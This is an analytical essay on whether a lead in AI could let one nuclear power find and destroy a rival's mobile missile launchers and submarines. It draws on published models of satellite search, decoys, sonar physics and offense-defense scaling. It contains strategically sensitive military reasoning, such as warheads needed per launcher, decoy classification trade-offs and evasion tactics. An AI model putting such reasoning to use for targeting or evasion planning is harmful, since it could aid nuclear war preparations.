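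Kokotajlo compares the contest to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. This represents a race in which each side makes progress entirely through its own work. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, the time gap shrinks. The wind represents public research and anything else that both sides get at the same time.

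The same reasoning applies to a seven-month lead if the doubling time falls from 12 months to four. If a public discovery speeds up both countries at once, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 1.5, but the laggard now needs only 2.3 months to catch up. If each country speeds up only when its own AI reaches a certain level, the leader speeds up seven months earlier, so its lead stays at seven months and its advantage grows to a factor of 3.4. In the timing model, when the laggard learns of the danger from its own AI, the window is about three months with a 2.3-month lead and eight with a seven-month lead.

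Leaks and secrecy determine which of these is closer to the truth. A commenter on the review suggested that spying might not speed up as much as research, which would let a leader hoard more of its research. Kokotajlo agreed this would count in the leader's favour but didn't know whether it would be enough to cancel the automatic shrinking of the lead. He still thought a single company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

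### What a fast takeoff would change

In a fast takeoff, AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. A leader seven months ahead might then find methods that the laggard could not recognise as possible, let alone counter. Software attacks would be ready sooner, and the laggard might not learn of the danger until the attack came.

Hardware would speed up less, because faster design does not shorten construction and testing (an instance of Amdahl's law, as Pimpale notes). Suppose the 36 months in the hardware case are half design and half construction and testing. AI that designed ten times faster would cut the total to about 20 months. If the 12 months the laggard needs for its counter are mostly production, the counter would still be ready at month 19, less than a month before the leader's hardware. The laggard would then be safe only if the leader were no more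 than just over seven months ahead. With a 12-month lead, the leader would have a window of about four months before the counter was ready.

This is the model's strongest reason to worry about a lead of less than a year, but it applies only if the leader's work speeds up and the laggard's production does not. If robots also halved the time the laggard needs to produce its counter, even a laggard 12 months behind would have it by month 18, and the window would disappear.

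Even with advanced AI, a warhead would take just as long to cross the Arctic, sensors would still have to physically detect a submarine at sea, and a president would still have to believe the result and give the order. Lalwani and Winter-Levy report that RAND Corporation scholar Edward Geist argues some of the problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI.

### Absolute thresholds

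For some tasks, it makes no difference how far behind the rival is. For example, a sensor might be listening for a submarine whose sound is a hundredth as strong as the surrounding noise. Averaging many readings helps because random noise partly cancels and a steady signal does not, but the signal's strength relative to the noise grows only with the square root of the number of readings. The seeker would need 10,000 independent readings to bring the signal level with the noise, and 250,000 to make it five times as strong. If the submarine moves away after 1,000 readings, no program can find it from that recording, because the recording doesn't contain enough information.

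A better AI might need fewer readings because it can identify the signal more precisely or combine data from several sensors. It might also design a better sensor. But if existing software already extracts nearly all the useful information from the recording, a six-month lead in AI is worth about as much as a six-year lead until somebody builds new equipment, which would take as long as in the hardware case.

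Flight times and construction impose similar limits. An interceptor has to reach a missile before the missile releases its warheads, or reach the warheads before they land, whatever the other country's AI can do. A satellite constellation has to be in orbit before it can detect anything. Being far ahead in AI helps the leader reach these thresholds sooner but does not lower them.

Thresholds also protect the laggard. A decoy only has to look like a launcher to the sensors the leader has. If AI from two years ago can design such a decoy, the laggard already has all the AI it needs for that countermeasure, and a bigger lead won't help the leader against it unless its better AI can tell the decoy from a real launcher. Similarly, a backup radio that is not connected to any network may stay safe from hacking however good the hacker becomes, though not from sabotage or a bomb.

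Being ahead matters most where each side's success depends on the other's skill, as when one AI searches for software flaws and another tries to fix them, or when one designs decoys and another learns to spot them. Even there, the lead may matter only for a while. If both countries follow the same path, the leader is alone above any given threshold for exactly the length of its calendar lead, whether progress is fast or slow. Faster progress puts it alone above more thresholds at once, which gives it a better chance of finding several weaknesses it can exploit at the same time.

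### When both sides' AI improves equally

If the lead stays the same but both countries' AI keeps improving, the improvements often don't cancel out, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They use a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments by attacker and defender, to examine what happens when both investments grow in the same proportion. In their models of ground invasions and of some cyber attacks, growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

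Their cyber model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *a* of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes *d*. On average, *a* × (*N* − *d*)/*N* of the flaws the attacker found remain usable. The table uses 100 flaws and compares an attacker that finds as many as the defender with one that finds 3.4 times as many, up to all 100. The factor of 3.4 is only for comparison, since a lead in general AI ability need not produce the same lead in finding flaws.

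| Flaws the defender finds and fixes | Working flaws for an equal attacker | Working flaws for an attacker that finds 3.4 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 31 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At low levels, the superior attacker has more than three times as many working flaws. When the defender can find 90 of the 100, superiority gives the attacker only one extra flaw, and when the defender can find them all, it gives none. A laggard can therefore protect its command systems without equaling the leader if it is good enough, in absolute terms, to find nearly all of its own flaws. One remaining flaw could still be serious, and the model doesn't include new flaws. A government that keeps adding software would have to find flaws faster than it creates them.

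Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that the defender does better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. This seems important for a laggard with near-frontier AI, especially if it copied the leader's models. Similar models may find similar flaws, so the laggard would repair many of the ones the leader hoped to use. The danger lies in the middle of the table, where a country may be less safe than it was when everyone's tools were worse.

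By contrast, Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that when missiles are fired at a ship defended by interceptors, equal growth in both probably favours the side firing the missiles, without any later reversal. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting and the defender fires two at each missile, 1% of the missiles get through, which is one out of 100, or ten out of 1,000 if both sides have ten times as many. After a disarming strike, the laggard is the side firing missiles, in retaliation. If the same pattern holds for nuclear missiles, equal growth would therefore help the laggard preserve its deterrent. The leader can prevent this only by improving its interceptors, buying more of them per missile, or destroying most of the laggard's missiles on the ground.

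When one country hides weapons and another looks for them, the seeker is the attacker in the ordinary sense, but it has the same task as Garfinkel and Dafoe's defender, because it must cover every place and one gap can ruin it. The zero-day formula can then describe launchers among hiding places. If a country hides 10 launchers in 100 places and the seeker can check 10 places, nine launchers survive on average. With 50 launchers and 50 checks, 25 survive, and with 90 of each, nine survive. As launchers and checks increase equally, the number of survivors rises and then falls, but the seeker has to check nearly all the places before that number becomes tolerable.

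Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern, and two of them are doubtful here. One is that the seeker can cover every hiding place at once. That may be possible for roads in a limited area, but the hider can use its own growing resources to add hiding places. If the hider always has twice as many hiding places as launchers, and the seeker can check as many places as there are launchers, half the launchers survive however large both numbers become. The other is that a thorough search of one place shows what is there. A submarine quieter than the background noise or a convincing decoy defeats the seeker even where its coverage is complete. If both conditions hold, enough AI on both sides eventually favours the seeker, but if either fails, equal growth may favour the hider indefinitely.

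*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a cyber arms race in which a defender that starts with the advantage can lose it as it spends more on AI. The attacker can degrade the AI that the defender has deployed, and its return from doing so rises in proportion to the defender's investment. A laggard that put AI in charge of its nuclear networks would be taking this risk. So would a leader that relied on AI to find the laggard's weapons, because each improvement in the search would give the laggard more reason to fool the AI.

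The defender may also fail to invest in its defences. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that are slow to update their computer systems, notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's favourable result depends on defenders investing. Nuclear forces get far more money and attention than an ordinary company's network, but a country can have near-frontier AI without permitting its officers to use it on the launch system.

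All of these models involve increases in something that already exists, such as flaws found, missiles fired or places checked. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) distinguish this from the arrival of a new form of force, whose effects are much harder to foresee. Most analysts before the First World War failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the advantage to the defence, although both were already in use. A new way of detecting or hiding submarines could be just as hard to judge in advance.

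## Search models: finding mobile missile launchers on land

Researchers can model the search for mobile launchers largely from public information, because roads are mapped and satellite orbits are predictable. Published models still reach different conclusions about whether an attacker could find every launcher. They differ mostly in their assumptions about what launcher crews do when they know a satellite is coming.

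### How the search area grows

Suppose a satellite sees a launcher, which then drives off at speed v. After a time t it could be anywhere within a distance vt, so the attacker has to search an area of π(vt)². At 60 km/h, that area is about 79 square kilometres after five minutes and 314 after ten. Halving the time cuts the area to a quarter. The real area is smaller, since a heavy launcher has to keep to suitable roads and ground.

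An attacker that has lost track of a launcher can still destroy it by bombarding the whole area it could have reached. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most unclassified models assume this kind of bombardment with nuclear warheads. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km (a round number chosen for illustration), the attacker needs about 11 warheads per launcher ten minutes after losing track of it, or about three after five minutes. For 100 launchers, that is about 1,100 warheads after ten minutes or 300 after five. The United States has about 1,770 deployed for all purposes.

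The launcher also keeps moving during image analysis and the warhead's flight. The table assumes a ten-minute flight and a launcher driving at 60 km/h. If a satellite passes every 24 minutes, the last pass was 12 minutes ago on average.

| | Minutes since last pass | Minutes of analysis | Minutes of flight | Area (square km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow analysis, 24-minute gaps | 12 | 10 | 10 | 3,200 |
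| Fast analysis, 24-minute gaps | 12 | 1 | 10 | 1,700 |
| Slow analysis, continuous coverage | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1,300 |
| Fast analysis, continuous coverage | 0 | 1 | 10 | 380 |

Faster analysis alone roughly halves the area, and adding continuous coverage cuts it to about an eighth of its original size. Most of the remaining area is due to the flight time. A warhead that could accept new coordinates in flight would reduce the area further, but it would have to be developed first.

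### The satellite models

The best-known model, by Lieber and Press (2017), covers a hypothetical American-led attack on North Korea. They mapped the country's roads, used software to work out which stretches a radar satellite could see from each position, and counted how often satellites came close enough to be useful. On average, a satellite passing within 1,500 km to the side could see 90% of the roads, and each satellite made about 2.5 such passes a day. If the United States and its allies pooled their 20 or so military and intelligence radar satellites, the time between passes could fall to 24 minutes.

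The model uses radar because cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that cameras in orbit can see land about 30% of the time. They checked a year of weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four would have been visible at once less than 1% of the time.

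Radar that sees 90% of the roads would not necessarily find 90% of the launchers, because it can detect a moving vehicle the size of a truck but another sensor has to identify what kind of truck it is. Lieber and Press treat identification as a separate task, and their figures cover only detection. They also accept that mountains block the view and that crews could shelter when a satellite approaches, though they think 24 minutes leaves little margin for error.

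North Korea is also a small country. Lieber and Press admit in a footnote that their results can't be applied directly to Russia or China, as Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88*. China has about 80 times North Korea's area, so its launcher crews have far more places to go.

The gaps between satellite passes may matter much more than Lieber and Press allow. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) describes a crew that waits under cover until the satellite has gone, drives during the gap and hides again before the next pass. A launcher driving at 60 km/h can move up to 24 km in a 24-minute gap. After ten gaps, or about four hours, it could be 240 km from where the attacker last saw it, and a circle of that radius covers a larger area than North Korea.

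The t in the area formula is therefore the time since the last sighting. A pass that finds nothing does not reset it, but does rule out the roads that were visibly empty. In the proposal, the attacker assigns a probability to each place the launcher could be. It points its sensors where they will most reduce its uncertainty, and the hider moves only when moving will increase that uncertainty again. Since the attacker has to know where the whole force is at one moment, it would have to keep up this search for days or weeks, in every kind of weather.

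*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated how well different constellations of radar satellites could track mobile launchers. MacDonald ran many random trials, then planned nuclear attacks on the areas where the launchers might still be. He found that a constellation able to track them needed 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. Even then, the other side could defeat it with measures that were cheap or already available.

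Cost is the weaker part of this case against tracking. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by orders of magnitude, and a tenfold cut would bring the cost of MacDonald's system down to tens of billions of dollars, which a superpower could afford. Small commercial radar satellites could already reduce costs, but by at most about half. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study in which each additional military radar satellite cost about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small ones for $5 million to $10 million, but each surveys about a hundredth as much ground per orbit, so matching one large satellite would take about 100 of them and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

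Fetter and Sankaran nevertheless think that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the ground persistently. The best design in the 2007 study had 21 large satellites and could photograph a given place at one-metre resolution only 20% to 40% of the time. Raising this to 75% would have taken 88 satellites. If an attacker achieves continuous coverage, crews can no longer rely on moving between satellite passes, and the result depends on the hider's other countermeasures.

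In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing modelled the whole attack, not just the search. He calculated what China could have fired back after a Soviet strike in 1984 or an American one in 2000 or 2010, and found that in every case retaliation was far from assured. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, applies his model to China's current forces and to a hypothetical force for 2035. It finds that China's retaliatory force remains quite small and that China should not expect any of its silos to survive a strike by accurate American weapons. If none did, China's deterrent would depend mostly on mobile launchers and submarines that the attacker fails to find.

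Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States attacked China in the years Wu studied, even though they had a fair chance of success in his model. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu explains China's deterrent as "first strike uncertainty", or denying the other side confidence that a disarming strike would succeed completely. On this view, AI would have to turn a fair chance of success into near certainty, which finding a few more launchers would not do.

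### What AI adds to the search

AI can speed up the search. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. It also has many pictures of Chinese launchers, some from public parades in Beijing, which it could use to train software to recognise them. The software could then search every image as it arrived, without waiting for an analyst.

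AI could also combine data from different sensors. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* describes using radar satellites to scan a broad area and optical satellites to examine what the radar detects. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, asked in Inside Science whether anyone could combine so much information very reliably and deliver it in time. Better AI might well make it possible at least to deliver the information in time.

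Predicting where a launcher will go may be AI's most valuable contribution, because it could shrink the search area without any new satellites. A model might learn that crews from one garrison prefer certain bridges, or that they stop near fuel depots. Commanders can break these habits by choosing each shelter at random. The model could then learn only the list of shelters, but an attacker that knew the list might bomb them all.

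None of this produces an image of a place that no satellite was observing. Imaging North Korea every five minutes would take about 115 satellites, assuming each makes 2.5 useful passes a day and the passes are perfectly spaced. AI can schedule existing satellites better and may help design cheaper ones, but until the new ones are in orbit, launcher crews will still have gaps in satellite coverage.

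### Decoys

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and builds 900 decoys. The attacker has seen all 1,000 vehicles and uses a classifier, software that sorts images into categories, to decide which ones to hit. The classifier dismisses 90% of the decoys but also 2% of the real launchers. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of identifying all 100 launchers is 0.98^100, or about 13%. On average, two launchers survive and the attacker wastes weapons on 90 decoys.

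The attacker can reduce the risk of missing a launcher by setting the software to dismiss fewer vehicles. Suppose the software gives every vehicle a score, and the scores of launchers and decoys form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If the attacker moves the cut-off until the software wrongly dismisses only 0.1% of launchers, the chance of catching all 100 rises to about 90%. But the software then dismisses only about 60% of the decoys, so the number of targets rises from 188 to about 460. The number of warheads needed rises from about 2,000 to about 5,000 at 11 per target, or from about 560 to about 1,400 at three per target. The United States could just about supply 1,400 if it had nothing else to hit.

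A second look helps the attacker a great deal. With two fully independent looks at each vehicle, the same software could keep the 0.1% error rate and still dismiss about 95% of the decoys, leaving about 150 targets. But it is hard to make the looks independent. A decoy with the right shape but no engine heat will pass as a launcher in a second radar image as easily as in the first. An infrared image would expose it, but the hider can then put a heater in the decoy. A lead in AI could matter here because each side is trying to think of a difference between decoys and real launchers that the other has missed.

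The attacker also doesn't know that the error rate is 2%. Fetter and Sankaran note that a country might not practise with all its countermeasures in peacetime, so the attacker can't be confident its software would work in a war. The attacker could learn from its mistakes in a long conventional war, but probably not before a nuclear strike. The hider might also use patterns designed to make the software misread an image.

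Besides using decoys, a hider can disguise real launchers as ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a programme to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked like a common semi-truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran think that nobody could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other trucks on Soviet highways, even with the sharpest satellite images. If there were 300,000 such trucks, software that misclassified only one in a thousand as a launcher would produce 300 false targets.

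### The hider's moves

A hider can do several things besides using decoys, and most of them don't need AI. The last column gives rough estimates for a country that already has a mobile missile force.

| Move | Does it need AI? | What AI could improve | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only between satellite passes | No | Timetables for hundreds of satellites; routes without a pattern | Hours to days |
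| Driving faster | No | Choice of roads; fewer accidents | Hours; years for new vehicles |
| Netting and roofs | No | Choice of sites; checks on what still shows | Weeks to months |
| Tunnels | No | Planning, but not much of the digging | Years, unless they exist |
| Decoys | Not for simple ones | Matching a launcher's radar image, heat and movements | Months |
| Missiles disguised as ordinary trucks | No | Design of a smaller missile and vehicle | Years |
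| Radio silence or false radio traffic | Not for silence | Convincing false messages in large numbers | Hours for silence; months for false traffic |
| Jamming or attacking satellites | No | Finding the best signal to jam a given radar | Minutes if the equipment exists; otherwise years |

Moving between passes is the quickest of these methods and perhaps the most effective against today's satellites. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) argues that simple changes in how crews operate can easily make mobile missiles survivable today, and that other researchers have implicitly assumed the crews would operate badly. The method becomes less effective as the gaps between passes shorten. If a crew needs three minutes to uncover the launcher and hide it again, a five-minute gap leaves two minutes for driving, enough to cover 2 km.

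The area an attacker must search grows with the square of the launcher's speed. Lieber and Press assume that in two hours a launcher could reach only roads within 75 km of its garrison, which implies a speed of less than about 37 km/h. If the launcher drove at 60 km/h, the attacker would have to search about two and a half times as much area.

Cloth netting can hide a launcher from a camera, but radar passes through it, so hiding from radar requires a mesh containing metal. A long stretch of covered road is better than a net over one parked launcher, because the attacker can't tell where under the cover the launcher is. A hider with near-frontier AI could test its camouflage by photographing its launchers from its own satellites and checking which ones its best recognition software finds.

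In *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*, Liu reports a former Chinese colonel's claim that the military has built an "underground Great Wall" of tunnels in which it can hide and move its missiles. Satellites can't track a launcher inside a tunnel. But construction on that scale is hard to conceal, so an attacker may know where many of the entrances are and try to block them.

Radio traffic could reveal the location of even a well-hidden launcher, because several satellites receiving the same signal can locate its source. To avoid this, crews can use land lines or very short transmissions. Fetter and Sankaran also expect generative AI to produce false transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and think a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. Producing false transmissions is one of the few countermeasures for which the hider's AI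 seems very important, although it probably wouldn't have to be the best in the world.

Interfering with satellites is riskier. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state could destroy satellites in a crisis to open gaps in coverage, but that this would be provocative and is less likely in peacetime. Destroying satellites would also work less well against a large constellation, which has spares and can receive new satellites quickly. Jamming the satellites' radar from the ground may be easier. According to the Stanton proposal, jamming could defeat the whole search at night or under cloud, because only radar can watch wide areas in those conditions. A laser such as Russia's Peresvet might blind a camera but would not stop a radar.

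The seeker can counter most of these moves, given time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other. But the moves are cheap compared with a satellite constellation, and the hider can use several at once. A launcher that leaves a tunnel between two passes, stops under a metal net and has nine decoys nearby is a much harder target than a launcher protected by only one of these measures.

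### In garrison and on alert

All of this applies only once the launchers have left their garrisons. In a surprise peacetime attack, the attacker would hardly need to search for them, so a lead in image analysis would add little.

Satellites could also warn an attacker that launchers are about to leave their bases. Fetter and Sankaran warn that persistent surveillance might detect a country preparing to disperse its forces, even if it could not track them afterwards. If both sides thought war was close, this would give the attacker a reason to strike before the launchers left. Watching a few dozen bases is much easier than watching a country's roads, so a small AI lead, or none, might be enough to detect the preparations. Lieber and Press think China plans to send its launchers to remote protective sites in a crisis, which would also expose them during the journey. An attacker that had identified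 the sites could wait for the launchers to arrive.

The hider can keep some launchers out all the time, but an attacker is much more likely to catch every launcher in a small patrol than in a large one. With the 2% error rate from the decoy example, the attacker has a 13% chance of catching them all if there are 100, but an 82% chance if there are ten. China would also have to keep warheads with the launchers on patrol, which it does not seem to do in peacetime.

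The attacker's position is much worse when the defender's launchers are on full alert. Pimpale, who is more optimistic about the attacker's chances than MacDonald is, thinks that satellites and AI could still locate most of the dispersed launchers. Even if an attacker destroyed 90% of Russia's, about 20 would survive with some 60 warheads.

### How long a lead the search requires

An attacker that still has to build its satellites falls under the hardware case of the timing model. Even a long lead may not be enough in that case, because the laggard can use the AI it already has to make nets and decoys before the satellites are ready. SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink communication satellites in April 2024, about five years after it began launching them in bulk. If a state could put up a large radar constellation in two to four years, and the only workable counter were a decoy that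 required the leader's present level of AI and then took a year to produce, the lead would have to exceed one to three years.

The United States and China are already building large satellite constellations for conventional war, though, and Fetter and Sankaran expect these to make rivals worry about their nuclear forces. An attacker with such satellites in orbit might lack only the software, so a lead of six months, or even six weeks, could be enough. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy because a force that depends on it can become completely vulnerable almost overnight without its owner knowing.

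That danger depends on the country hiding its launchers having taken very few precautions beforehand. Crews that already move between satellite passes and practise with nets and decoys are partly protected even against unfamiliar software, because the satellites don't supply the images it needs. These precautions require discipline more than advanced technology, so a country behind in AI could adopt them now. It is less certain that its crews would keep them up for years, and the models mostly assume either that crews behave perfectly or that they take no precautions.

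The models also mainly cover searches from above. Lieber and Press mention sensors hidden beside roads and spying through computer networks, either of which could reveal a launcher's position when no satellite was overhead. An attacker that could read the army's movement orders would know which shelter each launcher was going to and could ignore the decoys.

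## Ocean physics and engineering: finding submarines

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so a satellite that can photograph a mobile launcher can't see a submarine far below the surface. Sound travels much further, so navies search mainly with sonar. Much of the dispute about AI and submarines is over how much more information a better computer could extract from the sound navies already record.

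### Sonar and decibels

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones (hydrophones) to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It gives off no sound, so it doesn't alert the submarine's crew. But it gives only the direction, and the hunter has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo, which gives the distance at once and works even against a silent submarine. However, the submarine's crew can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the echo, so they have a chance to move away.

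Engineers measure sound in decibels. Every 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten, and 6 decibels multiplies it by about four. If sound spreads evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), a listener twice as far away receives a quarter of the power, or 6 decibels less. Software that is 6 decibels better at extracting a signal from noise therefore doubles the range at which a hunter can detect a submarine. The range drops back to where it was if the submarine then becomes 6 decibels quieter or the background noise rises by 6 decibels.

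Gaining 6 decibels is hard. A passive sonar that simply adds up sound energy has to listen about 16 times as long, because the benefit grows only with the square root of the number of readings. If one minute was enough before, it now needs 16, and a submarine moving at 10 km/h travels more than 2.5 km in that time. Four times as many hydrophones could also provide the gain, but Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that longer arrays need longer vehicles to carry them or more careful manoeuvring to tow them. The ocean also distorts sound over time and distance, which limits the gain from either method.

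So far, quieter submarines have more than offset improvements in detection. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, thinks passive detection ranges are shrinking for all submarines despite better processing. Nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found in simulations that warming is also reducing detection ranges in most of the areas it studied. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, shipping noise has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade. At that rate, the added noise would cancel a 6-decibel improvement from better software in about six years.

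Local conditions can matter even more. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can alter sound loss by 20 to 30 decibels. If sound spreads spherically, a 20-decibel difference changes the detection range tenfold.

### False contacts and tracking

A navy can set its detection software to report fainter sounds, which catches more submarines but also causes more false alarms. Submarines are so rare that most alarms will be false even with a very accurate detector.

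Suppose a navy divides an area of ocean into 100,000 cells, five of which contain a submarine. Its detector has a 99% chance of detecting a submarine in a cell and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in an empty one. One pass over the area produces about five true contacts and 100 false ones, so each contact has less than a 5% chance of being a submarine.

Quieter submarines make this much worse. Suppose the software's scores for noise and for submarines form two overlapping bell curves, as in the earlier example of launchers and decoys. If the submarines become 6 decibels quieter, the chance of detecting one at the same distance falls from 99% to about 4%. The navy could restore the 99% chance by making the detector more sensitive, but the detector would then report a submarine in about 83% of empty cells.

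A quick second look would remove most of the original 100 false contacts. Suppose the area is 3 million square kilometres, so each cell covers 30 square kilometres. If the false alarms are random and the navy rechecks the 105 suspicious cells immediately, it will usually be left with only the five submarines. After an hour, a submarine moving at 10 km/h could be in any of about ten cells around its first position, and rechecking the cells around all 105 contacts would add about one false contact. After ten hours, it could be in any of about 1,000 cells, and the navy would have to search nearly the whole area again.

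A wreck will survive a second look however quick it is and, as with launchers on land, so will a good decoy.

Tracking software joins contacts made at different times into a path that a submarine could have followed. It works well when the sensors search often and false alarms are few. With too many false alarms, it connects unrelated sounds and produces convincing tracks of submarines that don't exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. That threshold differs between systems, but for a given set of sensors, no lead in AI removes it.

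Better AI could reduce false alarms before tracking starts. It could also combine raw data from many sensors and look for a moving source before deciding whether any one sound is a submarine. Combining the data this way works better for weak signals, but the sensors have to send far more data, and an enemy can jam or cut the links that carry it.

### Hunting in protected waters

China and Russia keep most of their missile submarines in bastions, areas near home that their ships, aircraft and sensors protect. Stefanick calculates how long ten American attack submarines would take to find five missile submarines in a bastion of about 3 million square kilometres. He favours the attack submarines by assuming that they know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in, detect everything within 10 km, have no false alarms, and face no interference.

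Moving at 10 km/h, the hunters would cover the whole area in 63 days. But the missile submarines are moving too, and some will move into water the hunters have already searched. The hunters would need about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding each one, and their chance of finding all five would then be 77%. After 60 days, their chance of finding all five would be only about 10%.

In the same model, it takes about 240 days to reach a 90% chance of finding all five submarines. If better AI doubled the detection range, the search would still take about 120 days. To finish in a week, the hunters would need a range of about 350 km. Under spherical spreading, they would have to detect a signal about 1,200 times weaker. That is an improvement of 31 decibels, far more than the few that better software might provide.

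AI might help more by predicting where to look. In an article published by City St George's, a university in London, David Stupples expects AI to learn how submarines navigate and avoid detection, and to forecast where they are likely to be. If this reduced the search area to a tenth, the 240 days would fall to 24, the same benefit as 20 decibels of better hearing. But the AI would need records of many past patrols to learn a navy's habits, and commanders can choose some of their movements at random.

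A navy can avoid searching for submarines by waiting outside a port and following each one as it leaves. Stefanick thinks this is the most plausible way to threaten a whole fleet, and the United States followed Soviet submarines this way in the Cold War. But a pursuing submarine that can detect only the direction of its target's sound generally has to be faster than the target while staying quiet, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

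A missile submarine can also expose an attack submarine following it by deliberately passing over friendly sensors, which then detect the follower. Even without such a trap, the defender may detect the hunter before the hunter finds a missile submarine. If the defender's sensors find hunters three times as fast as hunters find missile submarines, a hunter makes the first detection only a quarter of the time. With one hunter going after each of five missile submarines, the chance that all five hunters make the first detection is then about 0.1%.

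Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, mainly because the defending navy has the advantage near home. There, it can connect sensors to shore by cable, recharge underwater drones and use active sonar without worrying about who hears it. It can also record its own waters continuously, which gives its AI better training data. A foreign navy has to do the same work far from home while hiding. China and Russia also have large stocks of naval mines, and Russia is developing Surrogat, an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 km. A simpler decoy can just play a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

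Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, for two broad reasons. First, noise, jamming and decoys put fundamental limits on searching and tracking, regardless of which country leads in AI. Second, American, Chinese and Russian sensors are likely to improve in parallel. That assumption could fail if American AI were several years ahead, although China would still have the advantage of working near its own coast.

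China's claims about its own sensors fit this pattern. UNITED24 Media's *China Builds Ocean-Wide Spy Network That Could Make US Submarines Visible* describes a planned network with five layers: satellites, surface drones and buoys, underwater vehicles, seabed sensors, and a command centre called the Deep Blue Brain. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles say such a system could cut enemy submarines' survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London, are sceptical. They say that this would require several layers of connected sensors and a lot of data on how each target sounds, and that the reports don't show that China has developed and tested all this.

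Even if the 5% figure were accurate, it would apply to submarines in the waters where China is building its network. American missile submarines can stay out of those waters, but American attack submarines have to enter them to hunt China's missile submarines. The network would therefore do more to protect China's deterrent than to threaten the American one. It is part of a much larger undersea build-up, which Horowitz (2026) calls arguably the most consequential since the Cold War in *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress.

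### Radar, lasers, magnetism and drones

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*), Sanchez (2026) examines the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines. He finds that only AI for processing passive sonar would improve detection, and he calls the improvement evolutionary rather than revolutionary. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

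An earlier summary of Sanchez's research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explains why the other technologies fail (SSBN is the US Navy's abbreviation for a ballistic missile submarine). Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the problems that limit detection now, and space-based sensors and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible. However, his judgement of AI relies on unclassified research, and a navy that had found a much better method would have good reason to keep it secret.

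Pimpale is more optimistic about finding submarines. He considers satellite radar, lasers and underwater drones as well as sonar, and argues that AI-assisted research could make these systems practical to build. But the cheaper hardware he expects would help only if detection is limited by the number of sensors rather than by what each one can detect.

A moving submarine disturbs the water, and the disturbance sometimes reaches the surface, where radar can detect it through cloud. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, the chance of detection fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep or the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are both slow and deep. More satellites would have more chances to detect a disturbance but would also produce more false alarms. Radar on aircraft might work better against attack submarines moving fast in shallow water, which would again help whoever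 controls the airspace over a bastion.

Lidar uses pulses of laser light instead of radio waves. Stefanick estimates that a satellite passing over at 7 km a second would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine three times, which takes roughly 2 kilowatts of laser power. That covers only a single line across the ocean. A strip 10 km wide, with lines 10 metres apart, would take 1,000 times as much power, or about 2 megawatts. AI might design a more efficient laser, but thick cloud would still block the light, and clouds cover the Taiwan Strait 50% to 80% of the time.

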